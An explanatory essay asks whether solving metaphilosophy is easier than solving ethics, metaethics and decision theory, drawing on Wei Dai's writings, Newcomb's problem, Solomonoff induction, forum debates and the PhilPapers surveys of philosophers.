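# Is it easier to solve metaphilosophy than the philosophical questions it would answer?

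## The bet and the questions it is meant to bypass

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, posted a short essay, *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), on the web forum LessWrong. He wrote that building an advanced AI that reliably does good seems to require either solving most of the outstanding problems in philosophy or solving metaphilosophy, and doing so within decades. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophy is, how it makes progress and how it ought to be done. Dai was not optimistic about either task, but he thought the second was "slightly easier, or at least less effort has already been spent on it".

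The bet that follows is to work out how people do philosophy well, teach that to an AI, and leave the remaining questions to it. Dai hedged it twice in one sentence. The word "slightly" limits the claim to a small margin, and the part after the comma shifts to a different claim, that few people have tried, which could be just as true of a very hard problem. The matter is still open. When Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought interviewed Dai in June 2026, the first topic listed in Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* was whether we need to solve metaphilosophy before we can trust AIs with crucial questions about the long-run future.

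In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai described philosophy as what people do with confusing questions when they have no other established method for answering them. He has since made this more precise, calling a question philosophical for as long as nobody has a serviceable, explicitly understood method for answering it. A method is explicitly understood if someone could write it down and teach it, and it can be serviceable without being formal or perfect. Mathematicians can settle a dispute by producing a proof, and chemists can run an assay, so even their very difficult questions fall outside philosophy on this account. Questions can also stop being philosophical. Physics was once part of philosophy, known as natural philosophy, and became a separate field when it acquired its own methods.

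An object-level question is a philosophical question about something other than philosophy itself, such as what is right or how to choose rationally. Metaphilosophy is the study of how to answer such questions. But nobody has a usable method for metaphilosophy either, so by Dai's definition it is also a philosophical problem, and whatever makes the others slow to solve may slow it too.

The three branches of philosophy that matter most for the bet are ethics, metaethics and decision theory. Ethics is the study of what is right and what has value. One of Dai's examples is whether our moral concern should extend to insects, or to reinforcement-learning algorithms, which are programs that learn from reward. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about, whether any are true and how we could know. If someone concludes that insects do count, for example, a metaethical question is whether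 every clear-thinking mind would have to agree, or whether the conclusion holds only for creatures built roughly like us. Decision theory is the study of what makes a choice rational given an agent's beliefs and aims. In his 2010 essay, Dai suspected that ethics depends heavily on the peculiarities of human minds, while errors in decision theory look like errors for any mind. The best-known open question in decision theory is a puzzle about two boxes.

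### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1 million or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the player chooses, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the choice. If it forecast one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box. If it forecast two-boxing, or expected the player to decide by tossing a coin, it left that box empty. The player knows all of this.

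| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for one-boxing rests on expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Let *p* be the chance that the predictor is right about a player, whichever way that player chooses. One-boxing is then worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000 plus (1 − *p*) × $1,001,000. At 99 per cent accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000. The two options break even at an accuracy of 0.5005, so a player who cares only about expected dollars would favour one-boxing even if the predictor were barely better than a coin toss.

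The case for two-boxing starts from the table. The prediction has already been made, and the million is either in the box or not. In each column, taking both boxes pays exactly $1,000 more, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. An expected-value calculation supports the same conclusion if the player uses a different probability, the chance *q* that the million is already there. Nothing the player does now can change *q*, so one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

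Both sides accept the table but disagree about which probability belongs in the formula. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the player acts a certain way, so the act counts as evidence about the box. Causal decision theory uses a probability that tracks only what the act would bring about. In the standard exchange, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* records it, one-boxers point out that they end up richer, and two-boxers answer that the set-up rewards irrationality and that a one-boxer who wins a million could have had $1,000 more. Some philosophers take a middle position, that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, even though the act itself is irrational once the boxes are in place.

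Nozick argued for two-boxing with a parallel case, which he restated in a reply to readers of Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers towards scholarship. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school. Nozick thought it would be plainly absurd for him to choose baseball because scholars are likelier to carry the gene, since his choice of career would be evidence about who his father was but would not change it. One-boxers appear to reason the same way about the box.

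They have not lost the argument yet, and Nozick himself explained why. A difficult case's resemblance to a clear one does not settle it, because whatever makes it difficult may also make its right answer different. Anyone who offers the parallel must explain why one case is less clear than the other, and the explanation must not give a reason to decide them differently. This rule about how much an argument from analogy can prove is metaphilosophy, though it arises in an object-level dispute.

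Of the first 148 letters reported in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), 89 favoured one-boxing, 37 favoured two-boxing, five proposed some form of cheating, and the rest denied that the situation could arise. The letter writers were not a representative sample, and a vote would not settle the matter anyway. More tellingly, Nozick complained that the two-boxers made almost no attempt to diagnose the other side's mistake. Each camp had an argument it found decisive, but the letters contained no agreed method for finding the flaw in either, which is what makes the question philosophical by Dai's definition.

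The puzzle is relevant to AI. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version without a predictor, in which two people who think exactly alike must each decide, in isolation, whether to cooperate with the other. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, yet each can be confident that the other will make the same choice. Two copies of one computer program would come closer to thinking exactly alike than any two humans. The program's builder also chooses its dispositions in advance, and at that stage the middle way in the dispute becomes practically relevant.

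### Why an AI would have to take a position

Dai has given two reasons, which demand different amounts of philosophy. The earlier one, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013), involves nearly every major area of the subject. Dai imagined an AI in charge of the whole long-term future. It would need a complete moral philosophy to know which arrangements of matter are worth bringing about, and moral philosophy depends in turn on the philosophy of mind, metaphysics, aesthetics and other areas. The AI would also need sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, or it could keep repeating the same mistake for ever.

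The later reason starts from a more ordinary situation, in which an AI sincerely serves its users while events move very fast by human standards. It must decide which alliances to join, how to bargain, how to respond to threats, whether to modify itself, and what it owes to other AIs that may or may not have experiences. Each of these decisions can depend on an unsettled question. For example, deciding whether to give in to a threat from a party that has already predicted the response closely resembles Newcomb's problem. Dai observes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that how to treat other AIs may depend on a good understanding of consciousness, and that defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require solving metaphilosophy itself. The AI could ask its users, but they may have no time to think the question through, or little skill at this kind of thinking. It could instead try to predict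 what they would conclude after years of reflection, but it may not be able to do so accurately by the time it must decide.

When Dai restated his case in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), the commenter William_S suggested that a pretty good future might need far less philosophy than the best possible one. Dai conceded a significant chance that we get lucky in this way, but said he would not want to rely on it. The objection substantially weakens the 2013 argument, whose long list of required answers comes from the aim of wasting nothing. It weakens the second argument less, because an AI with modest goals still has to bargain and decide how to treat other AIs, and it can make a serious mistake in either.

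### Three ways to supply the answers

In the 2013 post, Dai divided the options for an AI's builders into three. In the first, which he called normative AI, the builders solve all the philosophical problems themselves and code in the solutions. This would be hard, because human philosophers have worked on some of these problems for centuries and made slow progress. The builders would also have to foresee every philosophical problem the AI might face. Dai could name a few future problems, such as what happens to rational choice when agents can be copied, but he worried about the ones nobody had thought of.

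A black-box metaphilosophical AI uses the minds of human philosophers without its builders understanding how those minds do philosophy. It might run a detailed simulation of a group of philosophers and act on their conclusions. Dai's general objection is that nobody can properly test or debug what they do not understand. He objected more specifically to designs like that of the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which the AI must become enormously powerful before it can run the simulation. Its builders could not safely test it beforehand, and for a time it would have great power but no philosophical competence. One commenter replied that the risk looks smaller if humans develop brain emulation themselves, because they could then test the simulated philosophers in the ordinary way before handing them over to the AI. Dai answered that he found it fairly convincing that cruder emulations or brain-inspired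 AI would arrive first, in which case a safe AI that waited for faithful emulations would come too late.

The remaining option is white-box metaphilosophical AI, whose builders understand philosophical reasoning well enough to specify it as an algorithm. This is the 2010 bet in its pure form. Dai thought it perhaps the most promising of the three options because no strong evidence shows that it is beyond human ability, but he admitted that the lack of visible progress gave little cause for optimism. He concluded that people probably cannot solve these problems with high confidence until they become significantly smarter, and he wanted work on enhancing human intelligence to come first. The case for metaphilosophy therefore rests on a comparison among options that Dai himself rated poorly.

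Real designs may mix the three routes, as Dai allowed from the start. For example, builders with a partial theory of philosophical reasoning could use it to guide how an AI learns from human philosophers. By 2019 his description of the black-box route covered any AI that learns philosophical reasoning from humans, which brings it much closer to how developers train language models on human writing. By then he had also added two scenarios that others had proposed: a long pause while humanity thinks things over, and AIs that stay under their users' control while some users work on the philosophy.

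Anyone deciding whether to back the white-box route first needs a standard of success. Dai's is that we should understand philosophical reasoning as well as we understand mathematical reasoning. This gives a direction but doesn't specify how to tell when we have succeeded, and a laxer standard would make the task look easier without making the AI any safer. Anyone making the decision must then estimate how difficult both routes are, and a modest error in either estimate could erase an advantage as slight as the one Dai claimed.

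One route may also depend on the other. Dai told Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, that "solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem", so an AI that arrives before we have made much progress on it probably won't be able to help much. Shah thought that if AI cannot help because metaphilosophy is hard, that is true whether or not anyone works on it today, and so gives no reason to start. He saw no argument for believing that AI would be unable to help only because we had neglected the subject. Their disagreement affects where to put effort now, because work that a later AI could do just as well can wait. Someone with a year to spend also needs to know how much that year would achieve on each route, which is a different question from which whole problem is easier. A moral philosopher and a machine-learning engineer may reasonably reach different answers.

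## Deciding what would count as solving metaphilosophy

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* told Dai that they did not see how people could ever know they had "solved" the subject. This doubt matters because we can't say whether metaphilosophy is easier than ethics or decision theory until we decide what would count as solving it. One person may take solving it to mean writing a program that does philosophy, while another has in mind a few techniques that work on more than one problem. These two could agree about everything philosophers have achieved so far and still disagree about whether metaphilosophy is easier.

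Dai has described a range of aims for work on metaphilosophy. Researchers could look for what unites the problems that people call philosophical, find explicit methods for some of them, or try to fully understand what humans do, or should do, when they solve problems in general. He grants that the last aim may be impossible, because there may be no fully general method. An AI developer could also look for a training procedure that happens to produce good philosophy, without understanding how philosophy works. The table lists four targets, starting with the most demanding. A target "replaces" an object-level question if reaching it would let people stop working on that question directly.

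| Target | What it would deliver | Object-level questions it could replace | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit algorithm for philosophy | A procedure that a machine could follow on any philosophical question | In principle all of them, provided the procedure finishes in a useful time | By inspecting the procedure and testing it on settled questions, though few exist and a new kind of question could still defeat it |
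| An understanding as good as the one people have of mathematics or science | An explicit account of what makes philosophical reasoning good | Disputes in which one side has made a mistake that the account exposes, possibly including Newcomb's problem | Opposing camps would accept the same verdict on an argument, as mathematicians do with a proof |
| Reusable methods for some classes of problem | Techniques that turn a hard question into a standard one | Only questions that fit the techniques | The methods would settle questions that their inventors had not looked at |
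| A training procedure that yields good philosophy without explaining it | An AI whose philosophical work is good for reasons nobody can state | Any question, if people are willing to trust the answer | Only by judging the AI's answers, which gets harder as the AI becomes better than its judges |

*Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, aims at an explicit algorithm. It defines philosophical reasoning as the cognitive algorithms people use to find valid ways to divide a system or dataset into parts, and proposes to start by formalising those algorithms. This definition fits the cases in which a science split off from philosophy. For example, physicists can mostly ignore psychology because earlier thinkers drew the boundary between the two in a sensible place. The definition fits Newcomb's problem less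 well, since one-boxers and two-boxers already divide the situation into the same two choices and two predictions, but disagree about what to do next.

Dai's own standard, an understanding comparable to that of mathematics or science, is much less demanding than an algorithm. Logicians can state exactly what a proof is, and a computer can check one line by line, but no program can decide every mathematical statement, and mathematicians still have to find the proofs. Philosophers who reached the same level would know what makes an argument good but would still have to think of the arguments.

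Another commenter told Dai a story that illustrates the third target. A community of philosophers makes a lot of progress on particular problems and notices that many of the solutions use the same few moves, which the commenter called "generators". A generator might translate a problem into one of several standard forms and then solve it in that form. The community also finds reasons to expect the generators to work on problems it has not yet studied. The commenter was willing to call this a solution to metaphilosophy, though how much work on individual problems it would replace depends on how many problems the generators can solve.

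Philosophers already have some small tools of this kind, such as the Dutch book, which a commenter mentioned under Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023). If a person's degrees of belief break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can offer a set of bets that the person will accept and that together guarantee the person a loss. This test works on beliefs about any subject, but a person can pass it and still believe almost anything.

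A later section covers ways to train an AI to do philosophy. For choosing a target, the relevant difficulty is checking the result. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is hopeful about such training but says the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable. An episode of Forethought's interview podcast discussed whether people could tell that an AI was superhuman at philosophy, given how hard it is to evaluate work beyond their own competence.

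### Solomonoff induction as a yardstick

To show how far philosophy lags behind science, Dai points to Ray Solomonoff's general mathematical method, devised in the 1960s, for predicting the next item in a sequence. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes the method as starting from a mixture of all computable probability distributions and updating on the data. An equivalent version uses a mixture of computer programs.

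The first step is to write everything observed so far as a string of 0s and 1s, and to choose a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. Every possible program then counts as a hypothesis about where the string comes from. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple hypotheses start far ahead. The next step is to throw out every program whose output disagrees with the data. The surviving programs then vote on the next digit in proportion to their weights. If *M*(*x*) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with the string *x*, and *x*1 is that string followed by a 1, then

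P(next digit is 1, given *x*) = *M*(*x*1) / [*M*(*x*0) + *M*(*x*1)]

Suppose the data are four zeros and only two programs fit them. One is 5 bits long and prints zeros forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints four zeros followed by ones. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/256, so the probability of another zero is 8/9. If the next digit is a 1, the first program no longer fits the data, and the second makes all further predictions.

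Nobody can run the full procedure, because finding out which programs will ever print the data would require solving the halting problem, which is to tell for any program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Still, Solomonoff's definition of ideal prediction leaves very little to judgement. Dai compares it to axiomatic set theory, which does a similar job for mathematics. He has challenged anyone who regards philosophy as just another science to come up with something like Solomonoff induction for philosophy.

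The challenge is a good test of how explicitly people understand a subject, but failing it doesn't show that the subject can't make progress, since physics progressed for centuries without Solomonoff induction. Meeting the challenge might not produce a usable AI either. Solomonoff induction can't be computed, and a counterpart for philosophy could likewise define the right answer to every question without giving anyone a way to compute it.

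The method's predictions also depend on the choice of computer. Different computers make different programs short, so on some machines "four zeros, then ones" is a simpler hypothesis than "zeros for ever". Someone using one of those machines would make the opposite prediction from the same data. Defenders of the method reply that the disagreement between any two machines almost surely fades as data accumulate. That is true of the full method, but it can fail for the computable approximations that people could run. The reply would be weaker still in philosophy, because a formal theory of philosophical reasoning would presumably also involve some free choices, and nobody has a stream of observed outcomes about which acts are right that could make the effects of those choices fade.

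Dai does not think Solomonoff induction is itself a complete standard. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, imagined aliens who claim that some physical laws are not computable and who sell sealed boxes that solve the halting problem. Human scientists test a sample box in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. A sensible buyer would start to take the claim seriously. Someone who followed Solomonoff induction exactly could not, because every hypothesis in the mixture is computable, so the aliens' claim starts with a probability of zero and no evidence can raise it.

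Dai argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that stating the hypotheses in a richer formal language, one that can describe such boxes, only moves the problem. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A box that decides the truth of every sentence in the richer language therefore has no description in that language, and the method again gives it a probability of zero.

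Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox. Any proposed probability distribution over the whole numbers gives some numbers a probability below an extremely small threshold. The phrase "the smallest number with a probability below that threshold" is a short description of one of them, so a rule that favours short descriptions should have given that number a higher probability. A commenter objected that the phrase doesn't count, since nobody can use it to compute the number. Dai agreed that it wouldn't count under Solomonoff's method, but thought it should under a correct account of induction. Another commenter suggested that if a box like the aliens' turned up, people should widen their definition of "computable" to include whatever it does.

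People could do that, but they would be using judgement that the formal method lacks. They would also have noticed the problem by thinking about an odd case and trusting their reaction over the rule. An AI that followed only the rule could not have noticed it. An explicit algorithm for philosophy carries the same risk, because it might contain a mistake that only the informal reasoning it replaced could have caught. Dai leaves open whether Solomonoff induction is still "good enough" for an AI in practice, and an imperfect formal theory of philosophy might be good enough too.

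### A method with no signal that it has finished

When mathematicians settle a dispute with a proof, they may need another round or two to find and fix flaws. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares this to the complexity class NP, the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, however long they took to find. In a philosophical debate, someone proposes an argument, others respond, and those responses draw further responses. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds is enough to settle every philosophical question.

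A commenter on the essay explained the difference by comparing individual steps. In a proof, each step follows from axioms by accepted rules, so a step that passes inspection is settled. In philosophy, people have not agreed on the axioms. Someone may later find a reason to reject any step, and someone else may then reject that reason. Another commenter objected that philosophers only have to find out how to solve problems, not solve the hardest ones themselves. If so, we can't necessarily judge how hard it is to find a method by how hard the hardest question is. But the search for a method is also a philosophical debate, and may have no natural end.

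Dai's second comparison uses an idea from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, and in its usual form it prints an answer and stops. Schmidhuber's General Turing Machine can change what it has already printed, and it may run forever. It solves a problem if it eventually stops changing its answer and the final answer is correct.

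A machine of this kind can even deal with the halting problem, in a sense. It prints "runs for ever", starts running the program, and changes its answer to "stops" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once, and its final answer is right for every program. But an observer who still sees "runs for ever" after a million years cannot tell whether that answer is final.

Dai thinks philosophy looks much like this, because people keep adjusting their views as new arguments arrive and never really know when they have reached the correct one. In an example from the comments, philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief for 2,300 years, by one commenter's count, until Edmund Gettier published counterexamples. Someone who surveyed expert opinion shortly before then would have concluded that the question was settled.

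The comparison overstates how reliable philosophy is known to be. A General Turing Machine that solves a problem reaches the right answer by definition, but nobody has shown that human philosophical debate reaches right answers, even in the very long run. Dai claims only that we have no reason to think such debate isn't a general way of solving problems.

This makes it awkward to claim that anyone has solved metaphilosophy. A proposed solution would itself be a philosophical conclusion that someone might later overturn, even after a long period of agreement. A builder with a deadline for switching on an AI must therefore accept a standard below certainty.

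The commenter who first doubted that people could know they had solved metaphilosophy also suggested such a standard. Researchers would build a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, then compare them with one another and with human reasoning not used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could act on whatever was acceptable under most of them. Their answers could differ, as long as each was tolerable and not disastrous by the other models' standards. Dai replied that researchers could easily miss an error nobody had thought to test for, because whole classes of philosophical problems may still be undiscovered. An explicit algorithm carries the same risk, but researchers could at least study its steps for places where they might fail.

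The AI entrepreneur Connor Leahy suggested a more practical test in the thread under *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He wrote that people who had solved metaphilosophy should be able to do extraordinary things, such as developing new forms of science very quickly or building organisations that last for generations. This test would rule out a theory that has no practical effect. But someone can be excellent at running organisations and badly wrong about whether insects matter, so the test works least well for the questions that led Dai to metaphilosophy.

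### Describing philosophy and improving it

A theory of philosophy could describe what philosophers do or set out what they ought to do. In the same thread, Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher, started with description. She argued that philosophy is a social and intellectual process in the world, done by people who want things such as understanding or fame, so a good enough theory of psychology and society would explain it. Dai answered that he was mainly interested in how philosophical reasoning ideally ought to work, just as decision theory concerns how people should choose rather than how they do. He agreed that a description would probably help, since people know so little about how philosophy works or how it should work.

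Dai wants the ideal version partly because he thinks humans do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise good philosophy. His example is the popularity of two-boxing among professional philosophers. An AI that had learned an accurate description of how philosophers reason would probably reproduce their mistakes. Any training procedure that relies on imitation carries this risk.

The example also exposes a difficulty with the ideal version. Two-boxers do not accept that they have made a mistake. If a theory of good reasoning favours one-boxing, they will count that against the theory, and one-boxers will do the same if it favours two-boxing. So people could not use its verdict on Newcomb's problem to confirm it without taking a side in the dispute it was supposed to settle. They would need grounds for the theory that both camps already accepted. Dai hopes for a theory that convinces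 many people, so that they will trust an AI built on it. He sees at least a chance that a correct solution would look obviously correct, especially if no wrong ones competed with it, but admits that many people might not recognise it.

Taylor suggested deriving the norms for philosophy from a general view of what people ought to do. For example, if it is wrong to lie, it is wrong to lie about philosophy. Most of the evidence for such a view would come from ordinary life, where people may find it easier to agree. But metaphilosophy would then depend on a large part of ethics, so a project meant to postpone the ethical questions would have to start with some of them.

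### Doubts that there is anything to solve

Leahy found it plausible that there is no correct metaphilosophy, and that humans make things up based on their starting assumptions and surroundings. In that case there would be no right way to do philosophy, just as there are no right preferences. He also took seriously the possibility that a correct metaphilosophy exists, because people discovered a deep, non-arbitrary notion of computation and might make a similar discovery about philosophy. He could call some philosophy good without believing in a single best method, just as engineers call one method of training neural networks better than another for the problems they care about.

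Dai replied that this was "definitely a possibility", that he had entertained it himself, and that he wished more people would study it. Another participant concluded that if no approach is correct, people cannot expect a smarter AI to discover the answer, and would have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand anything over to it. Leahy called this conclusion not unreasonable. According to a further comment, a powerful mind can have almost any final goals, and its initial probabilities and decision theory may be free choices too, so somebody would have to make sure that an AI's choices match the ones people want. On this view there is still something to solve, but solving it is closer to writing down a considered preference than to finding a truth. That might be easier for people who already know what they endorse, though people who disagree would have to bargain.

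Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, doubts that "philosophy" is a natural category. She thinks it consists of all the domains in which people have not agreed on clear criteria of success, for reasons that may be partly coincidental, so a general theory of it might not exist. She would start with a theory of agents, meaning systems that learn and act towards goals, and then build models of agents that reason about philosophical questions. Each model would solve a special case of metaphilosophy. One might describe an agent that invents a theory of agents to improve its own thinking, and another an agent that learns to formalise what it knows only intuitively, which Kosoy compares to translating from a private internal language into one that others can read.

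Kosoy admitted that a theory of agents is itself a philosophical problem, so anyone who works on it already relies on some metaphilosophy. She thought a rough one would do, and pointed out that people who work on metaphilosophy directly have the same problem. In her version, an answer is good if, after enough reflection, it seems intuitive, logically consistent and parsimonious. She also sketched how a theory of agents could make these terms precise. Parsimony would become a preference for simple hypotheses, as in Solomonoff induction, and intuition would be reasoning at the agent's core that the agent cannot inspect. A commenter replied that intuitions vary, which is one reason philosophers disagree. Kosoy's sketch does not remove that problem, since two agents with different cores could each meet her standard and reach different conclusions.

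Dai can accept much of this. His own list of open questions includes whether philosophical problems have anything in common besides the lack of an explicit method. His hope rests more on how people work than on what they study. Humans seem able to make slow progress on a wide variety of problems that confuse them at first, and they could be using a single method even if the problems have little in common. Kosoy's route would still give a researcher something definite to do this year, and if it succeeded, it would probably reach the third target before the second.

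Taylor's own view raises a different doubt, that a theory of philosophy may have no foundations. She sees philosophy as one of many kinds of understanding that shape one another, none of which is the foundation for the rest. This looks circular, because one needs a theory of norms to do metaphilosophy, metaphilosophy to do better philosophy, and philosophy to get a theory of norms. Taylor compared this to compilers, the programs that translate code into a form a computer can run. Programmers use an early version of a compiler to build the next one, and nobody objects to the circularity. Dai said he would like ultimate foundations in a simple framework but would take whatever he could get.

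That is a reasonable answer for someone who wants better philosophy, but less so for someone who wants to know when to trust it. A programmer can run a new compiler on test cases and see at once if it fails, whereas a flaw in a theory of norms may affect the standards people use to judge the next theory. Taylor herself said that some circular-looking arguments can be made sound and others cannot, and she offered only a speculative idea about how to tell them apart.

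### The trade-off between reach and difficulty

In a year, a researcher could plausibly refine a tool like the Dutch book or build one of Kosoy's models. Either would be progress in metaphilosophy, but it would leave moral philosophers with almost as much to do as before. An explicit algorithm for doing philosophy could in principle do all of that work. Yet even for prediction, where data are plentiful and Solomonoff had a formal definition by the 1960s, researchers still have only an ideal method that no computer can carry out and that Dai considers incomplete.

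Training without understanding may be within reach, and the resulting AI would answer any question put to it, but people could safely rely only on the answers they have some way of checking, so this approach still faces the trade-off. Dai's standard, an understanding as good as that of mathematics or science, is a compromise. Meeting it would not by itself produce the answers, but it might give people an agreed way to recognise a bad argument, which they lack in Newcomb's problem. The claim that metaphilosophy is easier is most believable for the modest methods, which would leave people with most of the work on the philosophical questions themselves.

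## What past work on each has produced

Past progress on a problem partly indicates how much another year of work is likely to achieve. We have reasonable evidence of past progress on object-level questions because the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their profession in 2009 and 2020. Nobody has comparable figures for metaphilosophy as a whole, though both surveys included a few questions about method.

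### Two surveys of philosophers

For the 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers wrote to the regular faculty of 99 departments. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a LessWrong post about the later survey, 89 of these were top doctoral departments in English-speaking countries and the other ten had comparable strength in analytic philosophy. In *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, Bourget and Chalmers report that 931 of the 1,974 philosophers replied, or 47 per cent. They thought this was enough to draw reasonable inferences about the whole group, though those who replied may differ from those who didn't. They published the full analysis of the thirty questions in *What do philosophers believe?* (2013).

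The 2020 survey had 100 questions and went to 7,685 philosophers, including some in smaller departments that teach only undergraduates and some in other countries who publish in English. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed it. To compare the results with those of 2009, Bourget and Chalmers looked separately at 100 departments like the ones surveyed that year, where 648 of 2,407 philosophers (27 per cent) took part. The table gives the share of respondents in each year who accepted or leaned towards one answer only.

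| Question and answer | 2009 | 2020 | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem: take both boxes | 31.4% | 31.2% | +0.5 |
| Newcomb's problem: take one box | 21.3% | 20.1% | −0.5 |
| Metaethics: moral realism | 56.4% | 59.9% | +2.7 |
| Metaethics: moral anti-realism | 27.7% | 25.8% | −2.7 |
| Normative ethics: deontology | 25.9% | 22.5% | −1.5 |
| Normative ethics: consequentialism | 23.6% | 21.3% | −0.5 |
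| Normative ethics: virtue ethics | 18.2% | 18.2% | +1.9 |

Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts. In normative ethics, deontologists judge acts by duties and rights, consequentialists by results, and virtue ethicists by the character they express. An answer's swing is the change in its share minus the change in the average share for all the answers compared. Virtue ethics had 18.2 per cent in both years, but the average for the three theories fell from 22.6 to 20.7 per cent, so its swing was +1.9 points.

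In eleven years, philosophers did not get noticeably closer to settling any of these questions. The largest change in the table, the rise in moral realism, could be due to chance with samples of this size. Philosophers who answered both surveys mostly gave the same answers, and most swings among them were below 2 points. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, but long enough to matter to someone who expects an AI to need answers within decades.

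In the wider 2020 sample, about 40 per cent of respondents skipped Newcomb's problem or did not know it well enough to answer. Of the rest, 39 per cent would take both boxes and 31 per cent only one. Specialists in decision theory favoured two-boxing more than other philosophers did. The survey doesn't show whether studying a subject changes people's views or people with certain views choose to study it, so the specialists' preference may not be a reason to defer to them. Few atheists, for example, would take it as evidence for God that 78 per cent of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists, against 17 per cent of other respondents.

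The majority for moral realism is also split. When the 2020 respondents chose among more specific accounts of morality, 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27 per cent favoured non-naturalism, on which they are not. Another 21 per cent chose constructivism, which holds roughly that moral truths depend on what agents would accept or are committed to. A developer who wanted to build the profession's view of metaethics into an AI would have to pick one of these, though none was favoured by even a third of respondents.

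### Chalmers and Stoljar on progress

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers (2014) argues that philosophy has obviously made some progress, but that philosophers have converged on the truth about their big questions far less than mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists have on theirs. He rejects the stronger conclusion that philosophers make no progress because they can't agree on their answers, which figures like these might suggest and which a post on OUPblog, Oxford University Press's blog, sets out.

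He measures convergence on the questions that a field considered big at the start of a period. Today's big questions would be a poor test, since disagreement is part of what makes them big. Ideally he would compare the 2009 survey with surveys from 1809 and 1909, but he doesn't have those, so he compares two lists of problems instead. David Hilbert posed 23 problems in 1900, and mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell set out the problems of philosophy in a 1912 book, and philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of them since.

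The comparison is somewhat unfair to philosophy. Hilbert was choosing problems for mathematicians to work on, while Russell was introducing general readers to questions that were already old because nobody had settled them. Still, only a very large correction would close a gap between ten and none, and the survey supports the same conclusion. In 2009, only one of its thirty questions had an answer with more than 80 per cent support, namely that there is an external world and we need not be sceptical about it. On 23 of the questions, the leading answer had less than 60 per cent.

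Chalmers's explanation is that a philosophical argument for a surprising conclusion, unlike a proof, nearly always has a premise that an opponent can easily deny. Opponents therefore work backwards from the conclusion they dislike to the premise they must reject, and reject it. Their position becomes more sophisticated, but the disagreement remains. Philosophers sometimes eliminate a specific version of a theory with such arguments, but rarely a whole family of theories such as consequentialism.

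He allows that philosophers have converged on smaller questions, especially on negative claims, and his leading example is that knowledge is not simply justified true belief. Even this convergence looks doubtful, since 24 per cent of respondents to the 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards justified true belief as the analysis of knowledge, more than half a century after Gettier's counterexamples. Some may have had in mind a strict sense of "justified" that rules the counterexamples out, but they would then be denying a premise of one of the most admired short arguments in philosophy.

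Agreement on small questions might still add up to answers to large ones if philosophers built on each other's results. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026), a paper for the Aristotelian Society, argues that they are very reluctant to do so. Philosophers now divide their work into small research questions, as scientists do, but they are suspicious of taking other experts' findings for granted, and some even consider it anti-philosophical. This reluctance would help explain why philosophers are publishing more without converging. It would also be a problem for people building an AI, because they would have to take somebody's findings for granted.

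In *Philosophical Progress* (2017), the philosopher Daniel Stoljar defends what he calls reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have solved a reasonable number of big questions and can expect to solve more. He thinks pessimists confuse topics with questions. Philosophers still discuss how mind and body are related, as they did in the seventeenth century, but they now use the same words for a different problem. René Descartes thought that the essence of matter was to take up space, and his critics asked how a mind that takes up no space could push it. Physicists gave up that conception of matter long ago, so nobody now faces quite the same puzzle.

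Chalmers can accept much of this. He mentions some forms of idealism as former big questions on which philosophers may have reached a consensus, but he thinks such cases are rarer in philosophy than in the hard sciences. Whether Stoljar has shown otherwise depends on how finely we distinguish questions. If every change in the background assumptions creates a new question, philosophers have solved a great many, but a new question has replaced each one. An AI that must decide how to treat insects needs an answer to the current question. Stoljar's history gives some reason to think that people will eventually find one, but much less reason to think they will find it before the AI has to decide.

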